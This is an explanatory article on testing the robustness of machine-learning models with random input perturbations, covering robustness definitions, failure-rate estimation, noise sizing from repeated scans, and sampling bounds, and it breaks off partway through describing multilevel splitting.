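# Testing the robustness of learned models with random variation in inputs and data sources

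## What it means to test a model with random variation

Testing with random variation is used to find out how a learned model will behave when the data it receives change. A learned model is one whose makers fit its behaviour to data instead of deriving it from theory, such as a neural network that classifies images. The tester randomly disturbs inputs, draws new ones, repeats a random process or changes the mix of data, and counts how often the model fails. The count is informative only to the extent that the simulated variation resembles the variation found in practice.

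Such tests are needed because some models did well before release and badly after it. *Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023) describes a model that matched certified ophthalmologists at grading retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease. In a field study in Thailand, it could not grade many of the photographs because the clinics were poorly lit.

### Three levels of variation in a scan-reading model

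Suppose a company has trained a model on 50,000 chest scans from one hospital, each labelled with a radiologist's verdict. Given a new scan, the model outputs "tumour" or "no tumour".

Suppose a technician scans a patient, lets her get up, and scans her again ten minutes later. Her health has not changed, but the two images differ because she lies a few millimetres further to the left, she has breathed in less deeply, and the detector adds noise. Within-input randomness is the variation that remains when somebody measures, runs or answers the same case again. The next patient differs from her in more lasting ways, such as age, build and old scars. Between-input variation is this variation among the members of a population of inputs. A second hospital has different scanners, different settings and patients whom other doctors have referred for other reasons, so its whole distribution of scans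 is different. Between-source variation is the variation among the distributions of separate data sources, such as hospitals, years or countries.

A good result at one level is weak evidence about the others. If a tester adds noise ten times to each of a thousand scans from the first hospital, the ten thousand results still come from a thousand patients and a single hospital.

The data-generating process is whatever produces the scans and the verdicts, including the people, the machines and the chance events. The training distribution is the probability distribution that the training data are assumed to come from, and a distribution shift is a difference between it and the distribution of the data the model receives in use. A perturbation is a change that a tester makes to an input, normally one that should not change the right answer. For example, a scan shifted by three millimetres still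 shows the same tumour. The perturbation distribution gives the probability of each perturbation. Simulated variation is drawn from such a distribution, while observed variation is measured in real data, for instance by scanning fifty patients twice.

### What has to stay stable, and under which changes

Researchers use the word "robustness" in many senses. Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues (2022), in *A.I. Robustness*, summarised 380 papers and judged the notion ill-defined. Freiesleben and Grote try to repair this with a definition that has four places to fill in. The robustness target is the thing that should stay stable, and the modifier is the thing that changes. The domain is the range of changes under consideration. The tolerance is the amount by which the target may move before the model stops counting as robust. In symbols, a target $T$ is robust to a modifier $M$ if

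$$d(T,\; T_{do(M)=m}) \le \alpha \quad \text{for all } m \in D,$$

where $D$ is the domain, $\alpha$ the tolerance and $d$ a measure of distance. The expression $do(M)=m$ comes from research on causality and means that somebody sets the modifier to the value $m$, as opposed to waiting for it to take that value. Nobody has to carry out the intervention. It is enough that the target would remain stable if somebody did.

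For the scan-reading model the four places fill up differently at each level. The figures are invented.

| | Same patient, scanned again | Different patients | Different hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | the model's answer for that patient | share of correct answers | share of correct answers |
| Modifier | position, breathing, detector noise | the group the patients belong to | the hospital that supplies the scans |
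| Domain | shifts of up to 5 mm, noise up to the level measured on this scanner | every age group among adults referred for a chest scan | hospitals in the country that use one of three makes of scanner |
| Tolerance | no change of answer | at most 2 percentage points below the overall figure | at most 3 percentage points below the first hospital |

A claim that a model is robust is incomplete unless it states the domain where it holds. Freiesleben and Grote point to the "no free lunch" theorems in learning theory, which imply that for any model there is some distribution on which its performance drops. The tolerance for such a drop also depends on how the model is used. They would accept a much smaller drop in a model that supports clinical decisions than in one that picks out emails from fraudulent academic publishers.

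Stability is also of little use on its own. A model that outputs "no tumour" for every scan is perfectly stable but misses every tumour. Freiesleben and Grote address this by treating good performance under training conditions as a precondition for a meaningful analysis of robustness.

### Searching for failures and counting them

The words "for all" make this a worst-case definition. Robustness fails if even one state in the domain moves the target too far, however improbable that state is. The alternative is to weigh each perturbation by its probability.

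Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, compares worst-case and probabilistic studies. Worst-case studies try to determine whether any perturbation of a permitted size changes the model's answer, how large a perturbation can be before one does, or which permitted perturbation does the most damage. A probabilistic study estimates what proportion of perturbations change the answer when they are drawn at random from a stated distribution. That proportion is the failure probability, and one minus the failure probability is the probabilistic robustness. Zhao interprets it as a long-run frequency, the share that would be reached in an endless series of independent draws. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) credits the framework to 2018 work by Webb and colleagues.

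Worst-case testing and random testing can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model. Suppose that, for one scan, one in a million permitted perturbations changes the model's output from "tumour" to "no tumour". The model is not robust at this scan by the worst-case standard, but a tester who tries a thousand random perturbations has only about a one in a thousand chance of finding one that changes the output.

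Whether the worst case or the failure rate matters more depends on who or what picks the perturbation. Somebody who wants to deceive an insurer can use the model's internals to find an image on which it fails, however rare such images are. Tocchetti and colleagues define adversarial perturbations as non-random changes that maximise the model's error, and distinguish them from natural perturbations, such as camera noise in low light, which are more likely to occur in the real world. A technician who positions patients is not looking for failures. If every scan carried the same one-in-a-million risk of failure, a hospital that makes 70,000 scans a year would meet a failure about once in fourteen years. Zhao likewise assigns worst-case measures to malicious settings and security, and failure rates to reliability and safety, where it is enough to keep the risk below an acceptable threshold.

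*Probabilistically Robust Learning*, a 2022 conference paper that reappears in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), proposes a middle position in which models are robust to most perturbations instead of all. The paper's reason is that training for average performance leaves models accurate but brittle, while training against the worst case is overly conservative.

This division of labour is sound, but it requires somebody to know the perturbation distribution. A failure rate calculated correctly under the wrong distribution does not describe any real hospital. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) addresses the case where the perturbation distribution is unknown. Freiesleben and Grote go further, arguing that assigning probabilities to whole deployment distributions often makes no sense or requires information that is missing. Their objection is strongest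 for hospitals, since a company with data from six of them has little basis for saying how probable a seventh of a given kind is. It is weakest for repeated scans, which anybody with a scanner and willing patients can collect.

Freiesleben and Grote's scheme can still include a failure rate. In the last two columns of the table, the target is a share of correct answers, which is an average over many patients within each group or hospital. "For all" then applies across the groups or hospitals. A tester can thus sample where probabilities are available and, where they are not, require the target to hold in every case.

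Drawing perturbations at random does not by itself make a test probabilistic. Zhao's example is randomised smoothing, which averages a model's predictions over many randomly disturbed copies of an input. Its purpose is to certify a radius within which no failure exists, which is a worst-case guarantee. The result of a probabilistic test also depends on what counts as a failure. Zhao counts a failure when the answer changes, so the model that always outputs "no tumour" gets a perfect score. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* counts a failure when some wrong answer scores at least as high as the true one, so the same model fails on every scan with a tumour.

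All of this concerns robustness on a single scan, which Zhao calls local robustness. Averaging this over the distribution of scans gives a global figure. For that figure to be relevant to safety, both the scans and the perturbations should reflect the conditions in which the hospital will use the model.

### Chance, ignorance and doubtful data

Specialists commonly divide uncertainty about a prediction into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the thing being predicted and cannot be reduced, while epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge that more data or a better model could supply. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (Gruber, Schenk and colleagues, 2023) defines aleatoric uncertainty as $Var(Y|x)$, the variance of the true outcome $Y$ among cases with the same recorded input $x$, and treats all other uncertainty as epistemic.

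They then show how far the boundary depends on what somebody chose to record. The roll of a fair die is the standard example of pure chance, yet a person who had measured its starting position and every rotation could predict the number. The same holds for an omitted variable $Z$, say a patient's smoking history, which does not appear in the scan:

$$Var(Y|x) = E\big[Var(Y|x,Z)\big] + E\big[(E(Y|x,Z) - E(Y|x))^2\big],$$

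with both outer averages taken over the values of $Z$ among patients whose scan is $x$. The first term is the spread that remains once the smoking history is known. The second is there only because nobody recorded it. From the scan alone, both look like chance.

So far the division only needs careful use, but Gruber and colleagues find it too simple, mainly because of what they call data uncertainty: uncertainty about how a dataset relates to the real world, including how it was made. Suppose, for example, that 2% of patients have a tumour, and that radiologists randomly mislabel 5% of scans from patients with tumours and 5% from those without. By the formula of Gruber and colleagues, 6.8% of scans would then be labelled as showing a tumour, more than three times the true share, because there are far more healthy patients to mislabel. A model that fits these labels perfectly reproduces the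 error, and a hundred times as many scans with labels of the same quality would not reduce it.

Such an error formally counts as epistemic uncertainty, because it does not come from chance in the disease and the epistemic category covers everything else. But Gruber and colleagues themselves call defining a category as whatever is left over vague and of limited value. This definition groups a training set that is too small with an undocumented labelling practice, although the two problems need entirely different remedies.

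Their figures on occupation coding, where experts assign people's descriptions of their jobs to standard categories, suggest how large the problem is. Experts from different institutes agreed on 57% of the codes. Two experts from the same institute agreed on about 71% at one institute and about 84% at the other. This is between-source variation in what counts as the right answer, and randomly changing the wording of the job descriptions would not have revealed it.

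For testing, dividing variation into levels is more useful than dividing uncertainty into chance and ignorance, because each level corresponds to something a tester can repeat and measure. The two divisions do not match. Variation between repeated scans of a patient is not irreducible chance, because averaging the scans reduces it. Nor is the variation between hospitals a matter of ignorance, since two hospitals still differ after a tester has learned everything about both.

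### What lies beyond the training distribution

Phrases like "beyond the training distribution" cover several situations, and Tocchetti and colleagues found that the literature uses overlapping terms for them. A patient at the first hospital with a very rare build is, strictly, still within the distribution, even if no training scan resembles hers. Prediction for her is extrapolation, and Freiesleben and Grote note that researchers dispute where the region covered by the training data ends. At a hospital with older patients or a noisier scanner, the inputs change while the relation between image and disease stays the same. In other cases the relation itself changes. A dry cough and a loss of smell were clear signs of COVID-19 in 2020 but had become less typical by the end of 2022, after the virus had mutated. A category may also be new. Gruber and colleagues imagine a photographer who trains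 a model on animals in European cities and zoos and then encounters zebras on safari. Finally, using the model can change the population, for example if patients who distrust algorithms start to avoid the hospital.

Random perturbation of known data can reproduce only some of this. The tester changes an existing scan within a chosen range and keeps its original label. This can imitate a noisier scanner quite well, but it cannot produce a disease that no scan in the collection shows. It also cannot imitate a change in what the correct label should be, because the label stays fixed, or reproduce the reactions of patients and doctors. Randomly altering the mix of patients, for example by giving more weight to older ones, goes somewhat further, but it still uses only patients already in the collection. To test the rest, a tester needs data from other places and later times.

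The work of testing a model in this way has a natural order:

1. Choose which variation to simulate, and measure its size in real data.
2. Estimate how often it makes the model fail.
3. Separate differences between inputs from randomness in repeated runs.
4. Vary the source of the data.
5. Check the simulated variation against observed variation.
6. Improve the model by training it with the same variation, and test it again.

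## Choosing which variation to simulate and measuring its size

A tester who perturbs inputs at random must decide which perturbations to draw and how large to make them. To build a perturbation distribution, the tester lists the causes of variation, finds repeated measurements, uses them to estimate the size and correlation of the variation, draws perturbations to match, and checks that the perturbations have not changed the right answer.

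### Listing the causes of variation

*Veridical Data Science* (Yu and Kumbier, 2019) describes the goal of data perturbation as imitating a process that could have produced the model's input data but did not. For the chest scans, this covers anything that could have gone differently between the patient's arrival and the moment the model received an image, including her position, her breathing and the detector noise. The paper also includes human decisions, such as how to clean the data, so the simulated variation should cover the software that crops and rescales each scan.

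The list helps the tester see which causes have effects that can be estimated from the available measurements. For example, two scans on one machine can't be used to estimate the effect of switching to a different machine. Some variation, such as the overall look of images from another manufacturer's machine, is too complicated for a simple formula, so researchers may train a generator to imitate it from examples.

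### Estimating size from repeated scans

Suppose the hospital scans fifty patients twice, ten minutes apart, and a technician measures the height of the lungs on every image in millimetres. Write a patient's two measurements as $X_1 = T + E_1$ and $X_2 = T + E_2$. Here $T$ is her own average lung height, and $E_1$ and $E_2$ are independent random errors with mean zero and the same variance $\sigma_w^2$. Subtracting one measurement from the other removes $T$, and the variances of the two errors add up:

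$$E\big[(X_1 - X_2)^2\big] = 2\sigma_w^2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \hat\sigma_w = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i^2},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two measurements of patient $i$ and $n$ is the number of patients. If the mean squared difference is 8, the within-patient standard deviation is $\sqrt{8/2} = 2$ mm.

Patients differ from one another much more, say with a standard deviation of 10 mm. A tester who has only one scan per patient sees mainly this larger spread. Using it as the size of the noise would overstate repeat variation fivefold, and can overstate the failure rate by far more. Suppose the model misses one patient's tumour whenever her lungs appear at least 6 mm shorter than her average. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 mm, this happens in about 0.13% of scans. With a standard deviation of 10 mm, it would happen in 27%,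 roughly two hundred times as often.

The formula assumes that errors are random and independent between the two scans. If patients are more relaxed the second time and breathe in more deeply, the differences contain a systematic part, and the formula overestimates the random variation. With an average difference of 2 mm, this part accounts for 4 of the 8 units of mean squared difference, and the random standard deviation is only about 1.4 mm. Errors that both scans share cancel in the subtraction, which makes the estimate too small. A badly calibrated detector, for example, distorts both images of a pair in the same way, so pairs made ten minutes apart don't capture the variation that pairs made a month apart would include. After a month, however, the patient's health may also have changed.

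Fifty pairs also leave some uncertainty about the size of the errors. If the errors are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for their standard deviation runs from about 1.7 to 2.5 mm. With ten pairs and the same estimate, it would run from 1.4 to 3.5 mm.

The same pairs show how the errors in different measurements are correlated. After a shallow breath, the lungs look shorter and the heart looks wider. To estimate the covariance of the two errors, the tester multiplies each patient's difference in lung height by her difference in heart width, averages the products and halves the result. Suppose the average product is −3 and the standard deviation of repeated heart widths is 1 mm. The covariance is then −1.5 and the correlation is −0.75. Across different patients the correlation may well be positive, because large people tend to have both longer lungs and wider hearts. If the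 tester used that positive correlation, estimated from single scans, the simulation would wrongly make hearts look wider after a deeper breath.

Any recorded scan already contains a random error, here with a standard deviation of 2 mm, so the difference between two scans of a patient has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{8}$, or about 2.8 mm. A tester who asks whether a second scan would have changed the answer should therefore draw changes of about that size around the first. Drawing changes of 2 mm assumes that the recorded scan shows the patient's average exactly. Detector noise needs particular care because adding an equal amount to a real scan gives it about 1.4 times the noise of any image the machine produces.

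### Giving each input its own noise

A single standard deviation for all patients may be too crude. Repeated scans of someone who is short of breath probably vary more than those of someone who can hold still. Scher and Trügler (2022), in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, allow for such differences by assigning a separate noise distribution to each test point. Their example is a temperature sensor whose noise differs between high and low temperatures.

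What they call real-world robustness is probabilistic robustness at a single input, calculated with that input's own noise distribution. For a model $f$, an input $x$ and a perturbation $x'$ with density $p_x$, it is

$$R(x) = 1 - \int L(x,x')\,p_x(x')\,dx',$$

where $L$ equals 1 if $f(x+x') \neq f(x)$ and 0 otherwise. To approximate the integral, the tester draws many perturbations from $p_x$, runs the model on each perturbed input and counts the changed answers. The original answer need not be correct. Scher and Trügler have in mind cases such as an insurer that rejects an applicant and wants to show that slightly different data would not have changed the decision.

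A common alternative is to measure the distance from an input to its nearest counterfactual, which is the most similar input that receives a different answer. Scher and Trügler argue that this distance does not measure robustness to chance disturbances, because it depends on only one point on the boundary between the answers. One of their examples is a model that gives a positive answer only when two features both exceed their thresholds. Suppose each feature has independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. If an input lies 1 above one threshold and far above the other, the noise changes the model's answer with a probability of 16%. An input that lies 1 above both thresholds is equally far from its nearest counterfactual, but the probability rises to 29% because noise in either feature can change the answer.

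The direction of the noise also matters. If a straight boundary is 2 units away, noise with a standard deviation of 1 towards the boundary crosses it in about 2% of draws, while noise with a standard deviation of 4 crosses it in about 31%. Looking up how probable the nearest counterfactual is under the noise distribution doesn't help either, because this also ignores how much of the boundary lies nearby.

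Scher and Trügler compared the two measures on a small dataset of iris flowers and one of radar signals, drawing 10,000 perturbations per test point. The measures ranked some inputs differently. Correlating the noise across features while keeping the total variance the same also changed the estimates on the iris data, but made little difference on the radar data.

Scher and Trügler's most instructive case is a model that uses ten weather variables to predict whether visibility at the airport of Graz in Austria will be below 10 km. The weather data come with ten alternative reconstructions of each hour, which play the same role as repeated scans. They used these to calculate a separate covariance matrix for every test point. The probability that the prediction would stay the same was close to 1 for many points and never below 0.5. Basing the noise on reconstructions is much better than guessing,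 but ten reconstructions can give only rough estimates of the 55 different variances and covariances in each matrix. The result also depends on whether the spread of the reconstructions matches their actual errors.

Scher and Trügler consider their method suitable only for inputs with few dimensions, because sampling cannot explore a large space. This seems too pessimistic if the aim is to estimate a failure rate, because the precision of that estimate depends on the number of draws, not the number of pixels. With images, the harder problem is specifying a believable distribution over a million pixel values. A tester can often avoid this by sampling values for a few physical causes, such as a shift in position and the depth of a breath, and computing the resulting image.

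### Perturbing tabular data

Many models receive a row of a table instead of an image, for example an applicant's income and debts. Prakash R, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing robustness of machine learning models using covariate perturbations*, a paper from the bank Wells Fargo, set out several ways to disturb such rows. In what they call raw perturbation, the change to variable $j$ is

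$$\Delta x_j = \epsilon_j \, b \, \sigma_j, \qquad \epsilon \sim N(0, \hat P),$$

where $\sigma_j$ is the standard deviation of the variable across the dataset, $\hat P$ is the correlation matrix of the variables, and $b$ is a "budget" that the tester chooses. If incomes have a standard deviation of 40,000 and the budget is 10%, every applicant's income receives noise with a standard deviation of 4,000.

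That may be a lot for someone who earns 20,000 and very little for someone who earns 400,000. Adaptive perturbation divides each variable into bins that hold equal shares of the data and measures the spread $s_q$ in each bin, smoothed across neighbouring bins. It then replaces $\sigma_j$ with

$$\tilde\sigma_{ij} = \frac{s_q}{\min(\max_q s_q,\; \sigma_j)}\,\sigma_j$$

for an applicant $i$ who falls in bin $q$. If the spread is 2,000 in a crowded bin and 50,000 in the highest one, the same 10% budget gives noise of 200 and 5,000.

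The matrix $\hat P$ makes the noise follow the correlations in the data. Independent noise for each variable can create inputs that cannot exist. For example, an applicant might have a mortgage of 200,000, other debts of 20,000 and a total debt of 220,000. Independent noise might raise the mortgage to 215,000 and lower the total to 210,000, making the total smaller than the mortgage alone. No lender will receive such an application, so the model's answer to it is irrelevant. Correlation-preserving noise avoids this because the simulated changes in the mortgage and other debts add up to the simulated change in the total.

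This protection covers only linear relationships. If a table contains height, weight and body mass index, it is safer to disturb height and weight and then recalculate the index. Prakash R and colleagues found that independent noise hardly disturbs the correlations at small budgets, but its distortion grows faster than that of correlated noise as the budget rises.

After adding noise, they set any value outside the observed range to the nearest end of that range, and they round variables that take only whole numbers. Rounding removes any change smaller than 0.5, so they enlarge the noise for these variables until it has an effect. They also advise caution with categories, because changing "summer" to "winter" while leaving the temperature at 30 degrees creates another implausible row.

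All these methods base the noise on differences between people, but repeated measurements of the same person can be used to estimate measurement error. For lung height, a within-patient standard deviation of 2 mm and a between-patient standard deviation of 10 mm give a budget of 20%. If heart width also has a between-patient standard deviation of 10 mm, its budget is only 10%, so the two variables need different budgets. If the aim is to imitate measurement error, the correlation between variables should also come from repeated measurements, because the heart and lung example shows that it can have the opposite sign to the correlation between patients. These faults matter less when comparing models at small budgets, which is the main use that Prakash R and colleagues propose.

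### Checking that the right answer is unchanged

A changed output counts as an error only if the original answer is still correct. For example, the label "tumour" stays correct after a small shift of a scan. But if the model's task is to outline the tumour, the correct outline shifts with the image, so the tester has to move the label too.

Adding noise to a scan does not change whether the patient has a tumour, but enough noise can hide a small tumour from any reader. To check for this, the tester can give radiologists a random sample of original and perturbed scans without telling them which is which. If, for example, they reverse their earlier verdict on 3% of the originals and 12% of the perturbed scans, the noise has removed information they need, and the tester should reduce it or report those cases separately. Text needs a similar check, because rewording a question can change its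 meaning.

### Two recent designs and the sizes they use

In *Robustness of Transformer-Based Fluence Map Prediction Under Clinically Realistic Perturbations*, Mgboh, Sultan and colleagues (2026) tested models that help plan radiotherapy. The models use a scan of the patient to predict fluence maps, which specify how each radiation beam's intensity varies across its width. The main dataset contains 99 prostate treatment plans from one institution. Mgboh and colleagues shifted the scans by 3 or 5 mm and rotated them by 2 or 5 degrees to imitate errors in positioning the patient. They imitated imaging noise by adding random values with a standard deviation between 0.05 and 0.20 to image intensities that range from 0 to 1.

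Mgboh and colleagues' best model, SwinUNETR, was fairly stable under shifts. The structural similarity between its maps and the correct ones (maximum 1) was 0.75 after shifts of 3 mm and 0.74 after shifts of 5 mm. Rotations affected it more. Its energy error, which they report as the value that a quarter of patients exceeded, rose from 7.3% at 2 degrees to 9.3% at 5 degrees. The choice of measure also matters. When the shift grew from 3 to 5 mm, an older convolutional network's similarity score barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.63, but its energy error rose from 10.5% to 14.5%. Over the range of noise levels, most of the models lost 10 to 15% of their similarity score, and the most sensitive lost over 20%.

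Small differences in these results deserve little weight. For example, SwinUNETR's energy error fell from 5.7% to 5.0% when the shift increased, which is hard to explain except by chance or some peculiarity of the test.

The evidence for these sizes is weaker than the phrase "clinically realistic" implies. Mgboh and colleagues support the shifts and rotations with references, including van Herk's 2004 article on errors and margins in radiotherapy, but they report no repeated positioning data from the institution that supplied the plans. They give no measurements to support the noise levels, the highest of which is a fifth of the intensity range. They test a few fixed sizes without saying how often each occurs, so the results show how performance declines but do not give failure rates.

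The correct output may also need to change with the input. Mgboh and colleagues move the scan but keep the correct fluence maps fixed, which is appropriate if the movement represents an error in the patient's recorded position. If the patient is actually 5 mm further to the left relative to the beams, a map that hits the tumour has to move too, and the test would penalise a model for moving it.

Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, are more explicit about these choices. Their benchmark tests models that use 96 hours of sensor readings to forecast air pollution, wind power, the state of an electricity transformer or road traffic. It simulates eight faults, one at a time. A severity $s$ between 0 and 1 sets the strength of each fault through a severity map,

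$$\theta(s) = \theta^{\min} + s\,(\theta^{\max} - \theta^{\min}),$$

where $\theta^{\min}$ has no effect and $\theta^{\max}$ is the strongest setting. For attenuation, which shrinks a signal, the factor runs from 1 to 0.25, so a severity of 0.5 gives 0.625. For every fault except missing data, severity also determines how many sensors are affected, up to half of those that record continuous values. The test draws $s$ uniformly at random.

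| Fault | Strongest setting | Documented behaviour behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | constant offset of 0.75 standard deviations | biases of 1.2–60% of the nominal value in aerospace |
| Attenuation | signal at 25% of its size | scaling factors of 0.3–0.7 in aerospace |
| Noise | standard deviation of 1 | experiments with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 times the local standard deviation |
| Spike | one jump of 7.5 standard deviations | one-step spikes and isolated outliers |
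| Time stretch | half the window stretched fivefold | poor timestamps and communication delays |
| Time compression | half the window compressed tenfold | delayed entries and clock faults |
| Stuck sensor | one value for the whole window | sensors stuck at a constant reading |
| Missing data | a gap of about half the window in all channels | losses from transmission and synchronisation delays |

For each of eight faults, Windmann and colleagues divided a model's average error under the fault by its error on clean data, then reported the largest ratio. They found that accuracy on clean data is a poor guide to accuracy under faults. On the wind turbine data, a network called ModernTCN had the lowest clean error, but its error under its worst fault was 0.397, compared with 0.368 for a simpler recurrent network. On the traffic data, stuck sensors nearly doubled the error of Chronos-2, a general-purpose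 forecasting model that had not been trained on the task.

The correct answer is more certain here than in the radiotherapy study. A faulty sensor does not change the future that the model has to predict, so the recorded future is still the correct target. Windmann and colleagues exclude faults that would change that future, such as a shock to the physical process or a faulty reading that causes a control system to react.

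Windmann and colleagues say they chose the final sizes for comparability and did not estimate them from how often or how strongly sensors fail in the field. They measure size in standard deviations of each channel over the training period, which poses the same problem as the spread between patients. In one experiment on the transformer data, they asked for six-hour forecasts of either all seven channels or the oil temperature alone. ModernTCN's worst ratio was 1.3 for all seven and 6.1 for oil temperature, where noise was the worst fault. One reason is that the model predicts oil temperature very accurately from clean data, so noise on the scale of a channel's long-run variation is very large by comparison. Only measurement can show whether a real thermometer is ever that noisy. They therefore present the benchmark as a way to screen models and call for validation against recorded faults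 before use.

### Documenting and defending the choice

Even with good measurements, an analyst has to decide which causes of variation to include and which repeated measurements are relevant. Yu and Kumbier's stability principle makes these decisions part of the result. It requires the analyst to specify a target, a perturbation and a measure of how much the perturbation changes the target. The perturbation must be well justified by knowledge of the subject and of how the data were produced.

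Yu and Kumbier accept that the choice of perturbations is a human judgement, which leaves the result open to the objection that it is subjective. They argue that ordinary statistics has the same problem, because an analyst who calculates a confidence interval also assumes a probability distribution, often without defending it. They recommend that analysts record their reasons alongside their code in a notebook covering six stages: question formulation, data collection, cleaning, exploration, modelling and interpretation of the results.

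For the scan-reading model, such a notebook would record that the 2 mm came from fifty pairs of scans made ten minutes apart on one machine, and so excludes changes in calibration. A reader could object that the company sells the model to hospitals with older machines. By this standard, the sensor-fault benchmark is better defended than the radiotherapy study, although neither measured its sizes in the setting where people will use the models. Documentation cannot replace a missing measurement, but it shows readers that it is missing. Writing the sizes down before the test also helps, because a tester who sets them afterwards can reduce the noise until the model passes.

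Yu and Kumbier also recommend relying only on conclusions that hold across all appropriate choices. The tester can apply this to the size of the noise. For the patient whose tumour the model misses when her lungs appear 6 mm too short, the ends of the confidence interval, 1.7 and 2.5 mm, give failure rates of about 0.02% and 0.8%. The model passes either way if the tolerance is 1%, but at 0.1% the result depends on which value is right, so the hospital needs to scan more patients twice.

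## Estimating how often random variation breaks a model

After choosing a perturbation distribution, a tester estimates the model's failure rate by drawing perturbations and counting failures. Judging what the count proves is harder. A thousand draws without a failure are good evidence against a failure rate of 1%, but almost no evidence against a rate of one in a million.

### One scan and a population of scans

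Let $f$ be the model, $x$ a scan whose correct answer is $y$, and $\delta$ a perturbation drawn from that scan's perturbation distribution $\omega(\cdot|x)$. With every wrong answer counted as a failure, the failure probability at the scan is

$$p(x) = P_{\delta\sim\omega(\cdot|x)}\big[f(x+\delta)\neq y\big],$$

and $1-p(x)$ is the local probabilistic robustness. Averaging over the distribution $D$ of scans and their correct answers gives the failure probability for the population:

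$$\bar p = E_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[p(x)\big].$$

Models with the same average probabilistic robustness can fail in very different ways. Suppose version A of the scan-reading model fails on 1% of perturbations for every patient, while version B fails on every perturbation for 1% of patients and never fails for the others. Both average 99%. A second scan nearly always corrects an error by version A, because the model misreads both of two independent scans of a patient only once in 10,000 cases. A second scan never helps with version B, because the same patients get a wrong answer each time.

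One way to tell the versions apart is to report the share of patients whose failure probability is at most some limit $\rho$. The result depends heavily on the limit. At $\rho = 2\%$, the share is 100% for version A and 99% for version B. At $\rho = 0.5\%$, it is 0% for version A and still 99% for version B.

Conditional value-at-risk, a measure from finance, avoids the sharp cut-off by averaging over the bad tail. For a quantity $Z$ with quantile function $F_Z^{-1}$, the average over the worst share $q$ of cases is

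$$\mathrm{CVaR}_q(Z) = \frac{1}{q}\int_{1-q}^{1} F_Z^{-1}(u)\,du.$$

Here $Z$ is the failure probability of a randomly chosen patient. For the worst 5% of patients, the measure is 1% for version A and 20% for version B. For the worst 1%, it is 1% for A and 100% for B.

Researchers also apply tail measures to the perturbations of a single input. If each draw counts only as a success or a failure, these measures add nothing to the failure probability. For a scan with a failure probability of 1%, the worst 5% of draws always contain 20% failures. Tail measures are informative when $Z$ is a graded loss, such as how far the score of the correct answer falls below that of the best wrong one. Zhao lists two alternatives for this purpose. The $\rho$-essential supremum is the highest loss that remains after the tester ignores the worst share $\rho$ of perturbations, and entropic value-at-risk is a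 more cautious variant of conditional value-at-risk.

Chance can easily inflate estimates of the tail. Suppose every patient's true failure rate under version A is 1%, and a tester draws 100 perturbations per patient. Some patients will have four or five failures by chance, and the 1% of patients with the most failures will show a rate of about 4.4%. To avoid this, the tester can identify the worst patients with one set of draws and estimate their failure rate with a fresh set.

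### Simple random sampling

Suppose a tester draws $n$ independent perturbations of one scan and the model fails on $k$ of them. The estimate is $\hat p = k/n$, and Hoeffding's inequality limits how far it is likely to be from the true value $p$:

$$P\big(|\hat p - p| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

For a margin of 0.01 at 95% confidence, the tester sets the right-hand side to 0.05 and solves for $n$:

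$$n = \frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2\times 0.01^2} \approx 18{,}444.4,$$

which rounds up to 18,445 draws. Halving the margin to 0.005 quadruples the number to about 74,000.

Hoeffding's inequality holds for any failure probability, so it requires more draws than necessary when failures are rare. If the true failure probability is 1%, an estimate from 18,445 draws has a standard deviation of 0.07 percentage points, far less than the inequality's margin of one point. That margin is also too wide to confirm that a model meets a tolerance of 0.1%.

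When the model never fails in the test, a more direct calculation works better. If the failure probability were $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ draws would be $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5%:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Three thousand random draws without a failure put an upper bound of about 0.001 on the failure probability. Lowering that bound to one in a million takes about three million draws without a failure. If the model processes 100 draws a second, testing a single scan takes over eight hours, and testing a thousand scans takes almost a year.

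A single failure in 3,000 draws raises the bound from 0.001 to about 0.0016, and bringing it back to 0.001 takes about 4,740 draws in total with no second failure. The tester must not simply continue until the bound drops below the tolerance, because every extra look at the results is another chance to pass by luck. Stopping early requires a method that allows for repeated looks. Zhao describes several, including a sequential test for text-to-image models.

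### More perturbations or more patients

These calculations require independent draws, and draws around the same scan are independent only as evidence about that scan. For the population average, let the tester take $n$ patients at random and draw $m$ perturbations for each. The variance of the estimate is then

$$Var(\hat p) = \frac{Var[p(x)]}{n} + \frac{E\big[p(x)(1-p(x))\big]}{nm}.$$

Extra perturbations reduce only the second term. The first term comes from the differences between patients, and only more patients reduce it.

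Version B is the extreme case. Suppose a tester draws 1,000 perturbations for each of 100 patients, giving 100,000 results. There is a 37% chance that none of these patients belongs to the 1% on whom the model fails, in which case the tester sees no failures. Treating the results as 100,000 independent draws would then give an upper bound of 0.003% on the failure rate, more than 300 times lower than the true rate of 1%. The correct calculation counts 100 patients without a failure, which gives a bound of about 3%. If the tester had instead tested 100,000 patients with one perturbation each, which takes the same computing time, the model would have failed about 1,000 times.

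For version A, the two designs are equally precise because all patients have the same failure probability. But a tester does not know in advance which kind of model they have. If the aim is only to estimate the average, and computing time is the limit, the best design uses one perturbation for each of as many patients as possible. Measuring the tail requires several perturbations per patient. In medicine, scans are usually scarcer than computing time, so it makes sense to use every available patient and add perturbations until the second term is small compared with the first.

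### Reaching rare failures in steps

Three million draws can bound a failure probability near one in a million, but estimating it with any precision takes many more. In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and Teh (2018) adapted multilevel splitting to this problem, an older technique that replaces one very improbable event with a series of fairly probable ones.

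The tester needs a score that measures how close the model is to failing. A natural choice is the score of the best wrong answer minus the score of the correct answer, so the model fails when the difference reaches zero. A typical version works as follows:

1. Draw 1,000 perturbations from the perturbation distribution and calculate the score for each.
2. Set the first level at the score that the highest 100 reach. A random perturbation then has a chance of about 0.1 of reaching this level.
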